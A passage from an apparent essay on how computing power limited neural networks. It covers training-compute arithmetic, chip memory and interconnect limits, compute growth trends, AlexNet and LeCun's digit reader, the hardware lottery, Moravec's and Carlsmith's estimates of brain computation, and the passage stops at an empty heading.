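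All of these figures are based on peak speed, and they mix precisions. The Cray worked at 64 bits, while the speed I have used for Colossus 2 is for 16 bits. Epoch AI's *Methodology* defines an H100 equivalent by its speed at 8 bits because, as far as Epoch knows, most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers. At 8 bits Colossus 2 is twice as fast, and a month is enough to train 8 trillion parameters.

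If a training run reaches 40% of peak speed, which is plausible for a large one, the network shrinks from 5.7 trillion parameters to 3.6 trillion, and training GPT-3 takes about nine minutes. The size of the data center is also uncertain. Elsewhere, Epoch AI puts Colossus 2 at 1.1 million H100 equivalents, which would lower the peak-speed figure to 4.9 trillion parameters. The size of the network grows only with the square root of computing speed, so none of these corrections changes it very much.

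Training GPT-3 in minutes would also be impossible in practice, because its batches have to be processed one after another. OpenAI adjusted the parameters after each batch of up to 3.2 million tokens, which makes at least 94,000 batches. To finish that quickly, Colossus 2 would have to complete one every 2.2 milliseconds, with about two tokens for each of its 1.5 million H100 equivalents. The chips would spend nearly all their time waiting for data from each other.

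### Memory, bandwidth and links between chips

A network of 1.9 million parameters would not have fit in the Cray-1's memory. NCAR's machine held a million 64-bit words, and training has to store at least a gradient alongside each parameter, so it had room for about half a million parameters. Training a network of that size would have taken only about two days, so memory would have been a tighter limit than speed. A programmer could have packed several low-precision numbers into each word or fetched parameters from disk, but both would have taken extra time.

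Vocabulary would have been another problem. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. If a network represents each token by 128 numbers, the table for that vocabulary has 6.4 million parameters, over three times as many as the whole network in the Cray example. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) gives a more complete formula for the forward pass:

$$C_{\text{forward}} = 2N\left(1 + \sigma_1 \frac{n_{ctx}}{N^{1/3}} + \sigma_2 \frac{n_{vocab}}{N^{2/3}}\right)$$

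Here N excludes the vocabulary table, $n_{vocab}$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are constants that depend on the shape of the network. Both extra terms shrink as N grows, so C ≈ 6ND works well for large networks but underestimates the computation needed for very small ones. For a language model small enough to train on a Cray-1, predicting single letters would have been better because a smaller vocabulary reduces the computation.

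Modern chips have much more memory, but a large network still doesn't fit on one chip. At 16 bits each, GPT-3's parameters need 350 gigabytes. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists 80 gigabytes of memory for the H100 and 180 for Nvidia's newer B200, so GPT-3 needs at least five H100s or two B200s. The network of 5.7 trillion parameters would need 143 H100s, and several times as many during training. Getting that many chips is a serious obstacle for a university laboratory, but hardly one for a company that has a million.

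Moving the parameters is harder than storing them. Each second, an H100 can read 3.35 terabytes from its memory, or about 1.7 trillion 16-bit parameters, and do about 10^15 FLOP. To use its full computing speed, it has to do around 600 FLOP with each parameter it reads. The forward pass needs only 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, so the chip has to apply each parameter to about 300 tokens every time it reads it.

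This is usually easy in training, because a batch can contain millions of tokens. It is much harder when a model answers a single user, because the model has to produce tokens one at a time. For each token, five H100s running GPT-3 would take 21 milliseconds to read all the parameters and 0.07 milliseconds to do the arithmetic. They would be waiting for memory more than 99% of the time, so companies process many users' requests together.

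Memory has also improved more slowly than arithmetic. Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found that AI chips' 16-bit speed grew 36% a year. An Epoch AI hardware report, which the Longterm Wiki reproduces, found that memory size and bandwidth doubled only about every four years. At these rates, chips become about 20 times as fast in a decade, but their memory bandwidth grows about fivefold.

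The links between chips set another limit. The most common way to spread training over many chips is data parallelism, in which several copies of the network process different parts of a batch and then combine their gradients. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph show that each copy must receive about two numbers per parameter for every batch. For a network of 5.7 trillion parameters, this is about 23 terabytes with 16-bit numbers. Developers can also split individual layers between chips or put different layers on different chips, but both methods also add traffic.

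Erdil and Schneider-Joseph modeled how large a three-month training run could get before the movement of data slowed it down. They estimated that with 2024 hardware, chips would start to sit idle significantly more at about 10^28 FLOP, and runs above about 10^31 FLOP would be impossible. The second limit comes from latency, the minimum time a message takes. Each batch has to wait for the previous one, and within a batch each layer has to wait for the layer before it, so only a certain number of batches fit into three months. Larger batches help only up to a point, because extra examples eventually add little to each parameter update.

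Colossus 2 would perform 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP in three months at peak speed, so the largest sites have reached the range where the model predicts the first losses. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph thought that faster links, larger batches, or networks with fewer and wider layers could still allow much larger runs, although some of these changes might be difficult in practice.

### Mixture-of-experts networks

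So far I have assumed a dense network, which uses all of its parameters for every token. In a mixture-of-experts network, each layer contains several alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small component called a router picks one or a few of them for each token.

In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simplified version, the network has L blocks, each with E experts, and the router picks one expert per token. The number of parameters is

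$$N = 2LE\,d_{model}\,d_{ff}$$

where $d_{ff}$ is the width of the middle of each block. The forward pass needs only N/E multiplications and additions per token. Doubling the number of experts doubles the parameters and leaves the arithmetic for each token unchanged.

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Training it took about 2.2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, one-eighteenth of what a dense network of the same size would need. For such networks, N in C ≈ 6ND is the number of active parameters, those used for a given token.

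The chips still have to hold all the extra parameters in memory, and they have to send tokens to each other if the experts are on different chips. Each expert also processes only a fraction of the tokens, so with 16 experts, a batch has to be 16 times larger for the chip to use each weight as often as it would in a dense network.

This makes "a large network" ambiguous. DeepSeek-V3 is larger than GPT-3 by total parameters but much smaller by active parameters. Compute limits the active parameters, while memory and communication limit the total. Anyone who claims that intelligence requires a certain number of parameters therefore needs to specify whether they mean total or active parameters.

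### How training compute has grown

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated the training compute of 123 notable systems and found that it doubled about every 20 months before 2010, roughly in line with Moore's law, and about every six months after that. The pre-2010 figure is quite uncertain because it comes from only 19 systems spread over almost six decades.

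They also identified a group of unusually large models, starting with the Go program AlphaGo in late 2015, whose training compute doubled about every ten months. They were not confident that these models formed a separate group. The choice of which systems to group together can change the estimated doubling time a lot. An earlier analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, based on 15 systems, found a doubling time of 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018.

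More recent data show no slowdown. According to Epoch AI, the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. By the square-root rule, this is enough to make networks about 2.2 times as large each year.

Faster chips explain only a small part of this. Epoch AI split the growth in the training compute of leading models since 2018 into three parts. Each year the chips became 1.41 times as fast, developers used 1.69 times as many of them, and training runs lasted 1.53 times as long. On a logarithmic scale, faster chips account for about 27% of the combined growth, more chips for 40%, and longer runs for 33%. (The three rates multiply to 3.6, while Epoch measured total growth of about 4.2 times a year. The gap arises because Epoch did not have all three figures for every model.)

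According to Epoch, the cost of training grows 3.5-fold a year while training compute grows fivefold, so each dollar buys about 1.4 times as much compute as it did a year earlier. That is close to the 49% yearly improvement in chip price-performance. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for 78% of the growth in training compute.

Some of the gain from faster chips comes from using more expensive chips. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives a price of $5,700 for Nvidia's flagship AI chip in 2016 and $34,000 for the H100 in 2022.

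*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) measured the speed of the machines themselves and found that the performance of the leading ones had doubled every nine months. Epoch AI attributes this equally to more chips and faster chips, each contributing a factor of 1.6 a year. Faster chips have a larger share here partly because a machine's speed does not depend on how long it runs.

I think most of the recent growth in training compute has come from higher spending. If developers had kept the number of chips and the length of their runs constant since 2018, networks could have grown by only about 19% a year, with chips improving 1.41-fold a year. Before 2010, training compute grew about 1.5-fold a year, which is close to what hardware improvements alone would deliver.

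Over the full fifty years, however, better hardware has mattered far more than higher spending, and no budget could have produced today's networks without it. In Epoch's cost model, a data center costs $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment. Colossus 2 has about 946 megawatts, so it would have cost around $36 billion, or about 770 times as much as NCAR's Cray-1 after inflation. It is more than nine trillion times as fast. Higher spending accounts for a factor of 770 in that speedup, and cheaper computing, including the move to lower precision, accounts for the remaining factor of about 12 billion.

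### What limits the spending

Developers are still spending more every year. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Large cloud companies pay for much of the construction, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that their capital spending was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the same quarter. But these companies can borrow, and electricity and chips are harder to get quickly than money. Epoch's case study of Anthropic concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

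Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, at 1,037 megawatts. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. A gigawatt site takes around two years to build, and the largest one under construction, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the record for power has doubled every ten months. More efficient chips account for the difference.

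Memory and packaging have limited the supply of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and of its capacity for advanced packaging, the step that joins the memory to the processor. They used only about 12% of the advanced processor chips, so factories could have made many more processors for AI. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027.

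The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing power used for the largest training runs grows about fivefold. If both trends continue, the share of the world's AI chips used by the largest run will double each year.

Training one of the largest models still takes a small share of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At 40% of peak speed, this would occupy about 1% of the world's installed AI computing capacity for three months, or all of Colossus 2 for ten days. The share could double several times before the world ran out of chips. A developer would run short sooner, because no single company owns all the chips, and the same chips also have to serve users and run experiments.

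Longer training runs will probably be the first of the three trends to stop helping. Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months do not make economic sense, because a competitor who starts later with better chips and methods can finish ahead. It expects frontier runs to reach that length around 2027. If runs then stop getting longer and the other two trends continue, training compute will grow about 2.4-fold a year instead of fivefold, and the size of the networks it can train will grow about 1.5-fold a year instead of 2.2-fold. Developers could avoid the slowdown by adding chips faster, but only if the memory and packaging plants can keep up.

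## Whether slow computers held neural networks back

Slow computers held neural networks back, but mostly after 1986. Until then, few researchers knew a good way to train a network with several layers, and faster machines alone would not have solved that problem. For about twenty-five years afterwards, researchers had the method but were short of both computing power and labeled examples, and the effects of the two shortages are hard to separate.

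Geoffrey Hinton helped popularize backpropagation, the standard training method, in 1986, but by the 1990s most people in machine learning had given up on it. In slides from 2015, *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets*, he wrote that "we all drew the wrong conclusions" about why it had failed. He gave four reasons: the labeled datasets were thousands of times too small, the computers were millions of times too slow, researchers chose the initial weights badly, and they used the wrong non-linearity, which is the fixed function that each unit applies to its summed input.

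The choice of initial weights and non-linearity did not depend on hardware, since anyone could have changed them on a 1986 computer with a few lines of code. The small datasets were not mainly a hardware problem either, because somebody had to find and label the pictures.

### Why deep networks trained so slowly

Backpropagation carries error signals backwards from the output, one layer at a time. The error signal of unit $j$ is

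$$\delta_j = f'(a_j)\sum_k w_{jk}\,\delta_k$$

where $a_j$ is the unit's total input, $f'$ is the slope of its non-linearity at that point, and $w_{jk}$ is the weight that connects it to unit $k$ in the next layer.

Each layer multiplies the signal by a slope and a set of weights. The logistic function, a common choice at the time, has a slope of at most 1/4. After eight layers, the slopes alone reduce the signal to at most 1/65,000 of its original size, so the first layers hardly learn unless large weights offset this. This is why the initial weights and the non-linearity both matter. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, has a slope of 1 for every positive input.

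A faster computer can partly make up for this problem, but doesn't remove it. Someone who can train a network for only a week can't easily tell whether it is learning very slowly or not at all.

### LeCun's digit reader, rerun in 2022

In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a network to read handwritten digits from zip codes. It had 9,760 parameters and learned from 7,291 small images. Training took three days on a Sun workstation, and the network misread 5.0% of the test images.

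Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, rebuilt the network in 2022. The original images no longer existed as far as he knew, so he shrank digits from MNIST, a later collection, to the same size. His laptop trained the network in 90 seconds without using a graphics chip, nearly 3,000 times as fast as the workstation, which had taken three days. The error was 4.1%, slightly lower than the original, but the images were different, so the extra speed probably didn't make the network more accurate.

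He then changed the methods and the amount of data. The last column of the table shows how long each run would have taken in 1989, estimated by scaling LeCun's three days in proportion to the number of images processed.

| Version | Images × passes | Test error | Time on the 1989 workstation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original methods | 7,291 × 23 | 4.09% | 3 days |
| Modern loss and optimizer | 7,291 × 23 | 3.59% | about 3 days |
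| Also randomly shifted images | 7,291 × 60 | 2.19% | 8 days |
| Also dropout and ReLU | 7,291 × 80 | 1.59% | 10 days |
| Original methods, more data | 50,000 × 100 | 2.74% | 3 months |
| Modern methods, more data | 50,000 × not stated | 1.25% | – |

Modern methods removed about 60% of the errors, and LeCun could have run them on his own workstation if he had known about them. More data also helped, but a hundred passes through 50,000 images would have taken his machine about three months. The apparent shortage of data was therefore partly a shortage of computing power too. Even shifting the images, which creates new examples without more labeling, requires more passes.

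Replacing the old non-linearity with ReLU in the original network made no substantial difference. That fits the explanation above, because a network with only four layers loses much less of its signal. Karpathy also ran out of easy improvements at this size, and thought that in 1989 he would eventually have needed a bigger computer to go further.

His figures also give an estimate of the training time on a 1970s computer. The network does about 64,000 multiplications and additions per image, so training it took roughly 6 × 10^10 FLOP. A Cray-1 would have needed about seven minutes at peak speed, or a little over an hour at a tenth of that speed. The images would have fit in its memory. So a computer that could train the 1989 network existed in 1976, and the strong form of premise 2 is false for networks this small. Researchers of the time lacked a well-known training method, and they probably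 could not have gotten access to a Cray.

### What graphics chips changed

By the 2000s researchers wanted to train much larger networks. In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) listed four recent deep networks with 1.6 to 3.8 million parameters, but they wanted 100 million. They trained their networks on unlabeled images, one layer at a time, using a method that, like backpropagation, consists mostly of matrix multiplication.

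"Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors" (2009) compared the training speed of neural networks on a GTX 280, a graphics card for desktop computers, and on a dual-core processor. The card was 12 to 72 times as fast, and its advantage was greatest on the largest networks. It trained a network with 45 million parameters on a million examples in 29 minutes, while the processor needed more than a day. At those rates, 20 million examples would take the card about ten hours and the processor at least three weeks.

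Programmers had to redesign their software to get this speed. When Raina and colleagues multiplied two matrices of a million numbers each, the arithmetic took only 0.5% of the 20 milliseconds required. The card spent the rest moving data in and out of its memory. They solved this by keeping the parameters on the card permanently. Their experiments measured only speed, and it was still a hope that larger networks would perform much better.

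Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, tested it with the same model of card. They asked whether deep networks trained by backpropagation didn't work or just needed more training time. Their networks were deliberately old-fashioned. They still had two of the four faults on Hinton's list, because they used a scaled version of the old tanh non-linearity and small random initial weights. They also had none of the layer-by-layer preparation that other groups thought deep networks needed.

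The best network had 12.1 million weights and misread 35 of MNIST's 10,000 test digits, an error of 0.35%. The previous record, from a more complicated method, was 0.39%. The difference of four test digits could easily be luck. It matters more that a plain network trained by a decades-old method did as well as any other method. A year later, the group reduced the error to 0.31% by combining several such networks (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs*).

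Training the best network of 2010 took 114.5 hours on a graphics card, which ran backpropagation 40 times as fast as an ordinary processor. The same job would have taken the processor about six months. Cireşan and colleagues estimated that processors had been at least 20 times slower when researchers first tried such networks on MNIST, more than a decade earlier. At that speed, the training would have taken about ten years.

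Still, a slower computer could have produced good results, though not the record. The same networks got below 1% error in under two hours on the card, which would have taken about three days on a 2010 processor and two months on one from the 1990s. The smallest network, with 1.3 million weights, reached 0.49% error, so making the network nine times larger prevented only 14 more errors per 10,000 digits.

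The experiment also needed more data, so it didn't test speed alone. Before every pass through the training set, a program rotated, stretched and warped the 60,000 images, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice. This works well for digits, which remain readable when slightly distorted. But warping a picture of a cat can't produce a picture of a truck, so researchers needed real photographs to train networks to recognize ordinary objects.

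### AlexNet

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist then at Princeton, started collecting those photographs in 2007. Her dataset, ImageNet, eventually had 14 million labeled images. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, Li and her student Jia Deng first calculated that selecting and labeling the images with undergraduates' help would take more than 18 years. They finished in two years by paying workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. So the internet removed the shortage of data. This also depended on computers being cheap, but not on AI laboratories having fast ones.

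From 2010, Li ran an annual contest on part of the dataset, with 1,000 categories. Support vector machines, an older type of learning program, won the first two contests with little improvement over existing work. In 2012, a network called AlexNet won by a wide margin. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) reported that the correct label was missing from the winning entry's top five guesses for 15.3% of the images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, but a single network missed the correct label for only 18.2%.

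AlexNet had 60 million parameters and trained for five to six days on two graphics cards, making about 90 passes through 1.2 million images. According to Understanding AI, the cards were hundreds of times faster than an ordinary processor. Even if they were only a hundred times faster, an ordinary processor would have needed about a year and a half for the same training. LeCun's 1998 network had a similar design but only 60,000 parameters.

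New methods also contributed. In a test on a smaller network, ReLU units reached the same training error six times as fast as tanh units. If the same factor applied to AlexNet, training it with tanh units would have taken about a month. Changing one line of code therefore sped up training as much as several years of progress in hardware. Shifting and mirroring the images produced 2,048 versions of each one. Without these, the network would have memorized its training examples so much that its designers would have had to make it much smaller. Dropout, which randomly switches off half of the units in some layers during training, also reduced memorization but roughly doubled the number of training steps.

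AlexNet combined a large labeled dataset, a large network and fast chips, so its contest result can't show how much each contributed. In a 2017 epilogue, Krizhevsky and colleagues called the labeled dataset the "essential missing ingredient". But they had also written that the size of their network was limited mainly by the memory of their graphics cards and by how long they were willing to wait. The failures of 2010 and 2011 show that ImageNet was not enough without a large network, and nobody could have trained this network in a reasonable time without fast chips. AlexNet's success in 2012 probably required both computing speed and the dataset.

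### *Perceptrons* and the loss of interest

Some histories blame the earlier delay on *Perceptrons* (1969), in which Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that networks with a single layer of adjustable weights could not perform certain tasks. Frank Rosenblatt had developed these networks, the basic form of the perceptron, in the late 1950s. The simplest example of such a task is "exclusive or", where the output should be 1 only if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A single unit can only divide its possible inputs with a straight line. If the four combinations of inputs are the corners of a square, the two that should give 1 are at opposite corners, and no straight line separates them from the other two. A second layer solves the problem, but researchers at the time had no good way of training one, and Minsky and Papert expected extensions of the perceptron to be "sterile".

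According to the popular story, the book stopped research on neural networks for over a decade. Papert (1988) complained that this history cast him in a "romantic story" that resembled a fairy tale. In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, Olazaran (1996) argued that the mathematics could be interpreted in more than one way. In his account, the view that researchers had to abandon neural networks took hold because symbolic AI, which programs machines with explicit rules and logic, was gaining money and authority. In *A Sociological History of the Neural Network Controversy* (1993), he called the training of networks with several layers a "reverse salient", the part of a technology that lags behind and holds up the rest.

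Lost interest and the lack of backpropagation explain neural networks' limited progress in the 1970s better than slow computers do, since a Cray-1 could have trained LeCun's digit reader. After 1986, researchers had backpropagation and were excited about it, but it still gave disappointing results on large images. Shortages of computing power and data explain those results much better than lost interest or a missing method.

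### The hardware lottery

The popularity of symbolic AI may have depended on hardware. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title to describe cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, even though it may be no better than its rivals. Ordinary processors are good at following complicated instructions one after another, which suited rule-based programs. A neural network needs huge numbers of simple operations, and on an ordinary processor the data for them has to travel through one narrow channel to and from memory. The field's languages, LISP and Prolog, also suited logic and were awkward for neural networks.

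Some researchers of the 1980s wanted parallel machines for neural networks, but custom chips were expensive and had too few buyers. In a comment on *The Perceptron Controversy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, a reader adds a plausible economic reason, which is that an ordinary computer saves silicon by reusing one small arithmetic unit, while a parallel machine needs many. Demand for video games finally solved the problem by funding the development of graphics chips. Hooker compares two projects with the same task to show how much the type of chip mattered. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognized cats, and a year later another team did the same with two cores and four graphics chips. In *Building High Level Features*, the Google team (Le and colleagues, 2012) noted that researchers usually shrank their networks and datasets to finish training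 in a practical time, and that this damaged what the networks could learn.

Hooker goes too far in writing that it "simply wasn't possible" to train deep networks on ordinary processors, since the Google team did so, at great expense. But her argument is a useful correction to histories based on speed alone, because two machines with the same rated speed can differ enormously in how well they run a given program.

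The hardware lottery also weakens the argument that the success of large networks proves they were the right approach all along, since they may have won partly because they suited graphics chips. Hooker's modern example is the capsule network, a computer vision design that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on graphics chips and TPUs. Nobody knows how good it would have become on hardware made for it, and Hooker admits that such alternative histories are hard to model. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) calls the effect "double-edged", since hardware that favors one approach also speeds up progress on it. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can influence what chipmakers build, so hardware is not entirely a matter of luck.

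### Moravec's long stall and Hanson's challenge

In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) had made a simpler argument about the whole of AI. He claimed that the computers used in AI research stayed at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990 because budgets fell as fast as the price of computing. Researchers had access to $10 million machines in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. Speed began to rise once the price could hardly fall further. Personal computers reached 10 MIPS in 1993 and over 100 MIPS in 1997, and according to Moravec, machines were suddenly reading text, recognizing speech and driving across the country.

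The timing is suggestive, but a single turning point is weak evidence because other things also changed in the 1990s. Hanson also pointed out that Moravec's examples came from fields that many AI researchers had long avoided because they seemed to need too much computing. Success in those fields is little evidence that faster computers would help in fields held back by a lack of knowledge.

Hanson also objected that computing power can be pooled. If progress depended on the speed of a typical researcher's machine, the field could have sped up greatly by firing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. If it depended instead on the fastest machine available to anyone, Moravec needed to show that no AI researcher had a fast machine before 1990.

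Moravec answered that AI had never had enough money. Even the few million dollars spent over decades would not have bought and maintained a serious supercomputer. Taking the equipment from 99% of AI sites and giving it to the other 1% would have made each of those a hundred times as powerful. With computing power doubling every year, that was a lead of about seven years, and he expected the political fallout to cut funding by 90%. Hanson replied that this would still be an improvement by Moravec's logic. (A tenth of the money for a hundredth of the researchers leaves each of them with ten times as much.)

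Some AI laboratories did have a fast machine, the Connection Machine CM-2, and in 1992 Moravec tried half a dozen ways of running a robot program on 4,096 of its processors. The processors spent so much time communicating that he never got more than about 40 MIPS, only twice the speed of his workstation. This supports Hooker's point that a computer's theoretical speed may be useless for a particular program.

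He also mentioned that he had run learning programs on a few dozen networked machines for weeks over holidays. At 20 MIPS each, two dozen of them would have had a combined speed of nearly 500 MIPS. Such a network is no use for controlling a robot, but it suits some kinds of learning, so the stall at 1 MIPS limited training less than Moravec's chart suggests.

In the end Moravec defended having many researchers. He thought that many discoveries depended on luck, and luck on "having enough lottery tickets". This is reasonable, but it means that progress depends on how many different ideas people try as well as on how fast their computers are. Hanson noted that without some such limit, the best plan would be to stop all research and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough. In the same discussion, Włodzisław Duch, who worked on computational intelligence, called speed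 "just one necessary condition". He recalled that Japan's Fifth Generation project had promised machines that could make enormous numbers of logical inferences per second, and that little had come of it.

### Modern networks on old computers

Hobbyists and companies have since tested part of the counterfactual by running modern networks on old machines. In *Running Llama on Windows 98*, EXO Labs describes buying a Pentium II PC with 128 megabytes of memory for about £119 and getting it to generate stories. The processor ran at 350 MHz, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI language model runs on a Windows 98 system with Pentium II*. The first two columns below are EXO Labs' figures. The third is an estimate of how long the same PC would need to train each network on 20 tokens per parameter, assuming training takes three times as much computation per token as generating text.

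| Parameters | Tokens per second when running | Time to train |
|---|---|---|
| 260,000 | 39.31 | 5 days |
| 15 million | 1.03 | 28 years |
| 1 billion | 0.0093 (extrapolated) | 200,000 years |

The speed for the largest network is an extrapolation because the network doesn't fit in the PC's memory, and the PC would spend most of its time reading from disk. Better software could shorten all these times, but even at one floating-point operation per clock tick, training would take more than two years for the 15-million-parameter network and about 11,000 years for the largest.

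As with McCarthy's waiting test, a machine that can run a trained network may be far too slow to have trained it. Writing one story takes a few hundred tokens, while training takes millions or billions. EXO Labs copied the finished parameters from a modern laptop, and somebody else had already done the computing needed to train them.

Supercomputers were faster than home PCs. The leading supercomputer of 1993 could have trained the network of 15 million parameters in about five days at its measured speed, and the leader of 2006 could have trained the one with a billion parameters in about the same time. Nobody used either machine for this. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, dates from 2017, and a researcher who asked for five days on the fastest computer in 2006 would have had no evidence that the result would be worth it.

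Training a tiny transformer takes much less computing power. Hackaday's *Training A Transformer With 1970s-era Technology* (2026) reported on a programmer who trained one on a PDP-11, a 1970s minicomputer. According to daily.dev's *Paper tape is all you need*, the network has one layer, fits in 32 kilobytes of memory and learns to reverse a sequence of digits in 350 steps, which take five and a half minutes. In *MacMind*, hammer32 trained a transformer with 1,216 parameters on a 1989 Macintosh to rearrange a list in a fixed order.

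These projects show that old computers could run the whole learning procedure. For networks this small, that supports McCarthy's view that the computers were fast enough and the ideas were missing. But the projects' programmers already knew that the design works on a large scale. In the 1970s, a few lines of ordinary code could reverse a list of digits, so a network that needed several minutes to learn to do so would have looked like a bad method.

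## How much computing a brain does, and the forecasts built on it

Nobody knows how much computing a human brain does. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) gives the most thorough estimate, that 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s is plausibly enough to match the brain's abilities. Other published figures run as high as 10^43. Moravec's later forecasts of when brain-like speed would become cheap have held up well, but human-level machines did not arrive with the cheap hardware. Since about 2020, forecasters have therefore asked how much computing it takes to train such a machine, and lately many have stopped using the brain as a guide.

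### Counting switches

In 1976 Moravec wanted a measure of computing that applied equally to a PDP-10 and a nervous system, and he took one from information theory. Suppose a machine can move from its present state to any of N next states, and the move to state $i$ has probability $p_i$ and takes time $t_i$. Its "compute power", in bits per second, is

$$CP = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{-p_i \log_2 p_i}{t_i}$$

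A completely predictable machine scores zero. The score is highest when all $N$ next states are equally likely. If every move also takes the same time $t$, the formula reduces to $\log_2(N)/t$.

In one microsecond, a PDP-10 could execute one of 2^5 instructions on one of 2^4 accumulators (fast storage slots) and one of 2^18 memory locations. That makes 2^27 possibilities per microsecond, or 27 million bits per second. Many sequences of instructions give the same result when reordered, so Moravec subtracted the logarithm of the number of ways to order a million instructions. This left 8.5 million bits per second, which he rounded up to 10^7.

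For the brain, he assumed 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not firing and able to change every millisecond. That gives 4 × 10^13 bits per second, which he called about a million times the PDP-10's figure. (It is closer to five million.)

Moravec's estimate for vision, which McCarthy used for his waiting test, gave a similar gap. The eye handles about ten images a second, so a PDP-10 that needed 160,000 seconds for one image was 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec then divided this figure by ten because a program need not apply every operation to every part of every picture.

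The information measure is weak because it counts variety and ignores usefulness. Forty billion light bulbs flickering at random a thousand times a second would score as high as a brain. Moravec also assumed far too high a firing rate. Carlsmith puts the average neuron at 0.1 to 1 spikes (electrical pulses) per second. At those rates the same formula gives a neuron between 1.5 and 11 bits per second instead of 1,000, and the brain's lead over the PDP-10 falls to a factor of between 7,000 and 54,000. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the assumed firing rate, though Moravec could fairly answer that he was comparing the maximum capacity of the brain and the computer.

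### Scaling up the retina

In the 1980s Moravec started again with a part of the nervous system whose job engineers had already learned to do. The retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, detects edges and motion before it sends anything to the brain. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gives the calculation in its final form:

1. About a million nerve fibers leave the retina, and each reports an edge or a motion in one patch of the image.
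2. The retina processes about ten images a second, so it makes ten million detections a second.
3. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain takes 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

The same steps are in *Brains, Eyes and Computers* (Moravec, 1998), a chapter of his book from that year.

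Step 4 is the doubtful one, because the answer depends heavily on what "as large as" means. Moravec describes the retina as less than a centimeter square and half a millimeter thick. A full square centimeter of that thickness would have a volume of 0.05 cubic centimeters, and the brain, at 1,500 cubic centimeters, would be only 30,000 times as large. Counting neurons gives an even smaller ratio. Moravec puts 100 million in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, a ratio of 1,000, which would reduce the total to 10^12 instructions per second. He recalled in 2004 that he had scaled by neuron count in the 1980s and reached 10^13. He switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

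Hans Moravec used the chess computer Deep Blue to check his estimate of the brain's computing speed. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 with special chips that processed moves as fast as a general-purpose computer of 3 million MIPS. That is about 1/30 of Moravec's estimate for the brain, and he thought Kasparov could plausibly apply 1/30 of his brainpower to chess. The check is weak because nobody has measured that fraction, and 1/3 or 1/300 would have sounded just as plausible.

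Carlsmith calls this approach the functional method. Researchers take the computing a machine needs to do the job of one part of the brain and scale it up to the whole brain. The inventor Ray Kurzweil applied it to the cerebellum, a region involved in movement, citing a simulation of 10,000 of its neurons that needed 10^8 calculations per second. At the same rate per neuron, the whole brain would need 10^15. Eric Drexler reached a similar figure in 2019 by comparing deep learning systems with the parts of the brain that do similar work.

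These estimates agree quite well, but all of them assume that the machine does everything the tissue does. For the retina, the evidence is mixed. Simple models of its output cells, which pass a weighted sum through one non-linear function, have predicted the cells' responses to films with a correlation of about 80%, compared with 85 to 90% between two recordings of the same real cell. Some researchers have instead used deep neural networks, which need at least about 10^7 FLOP/s per cell. If the computation grew in proportion to the number of cells, the million output cells would need 10^13 FLOP/s, ten thousand times Moravec's figure for the entire retina. Carlsmith gives the functional method less weight than a direct count of what neurons do, partly because the retina may not be typical of the brain.

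### Counting spikes

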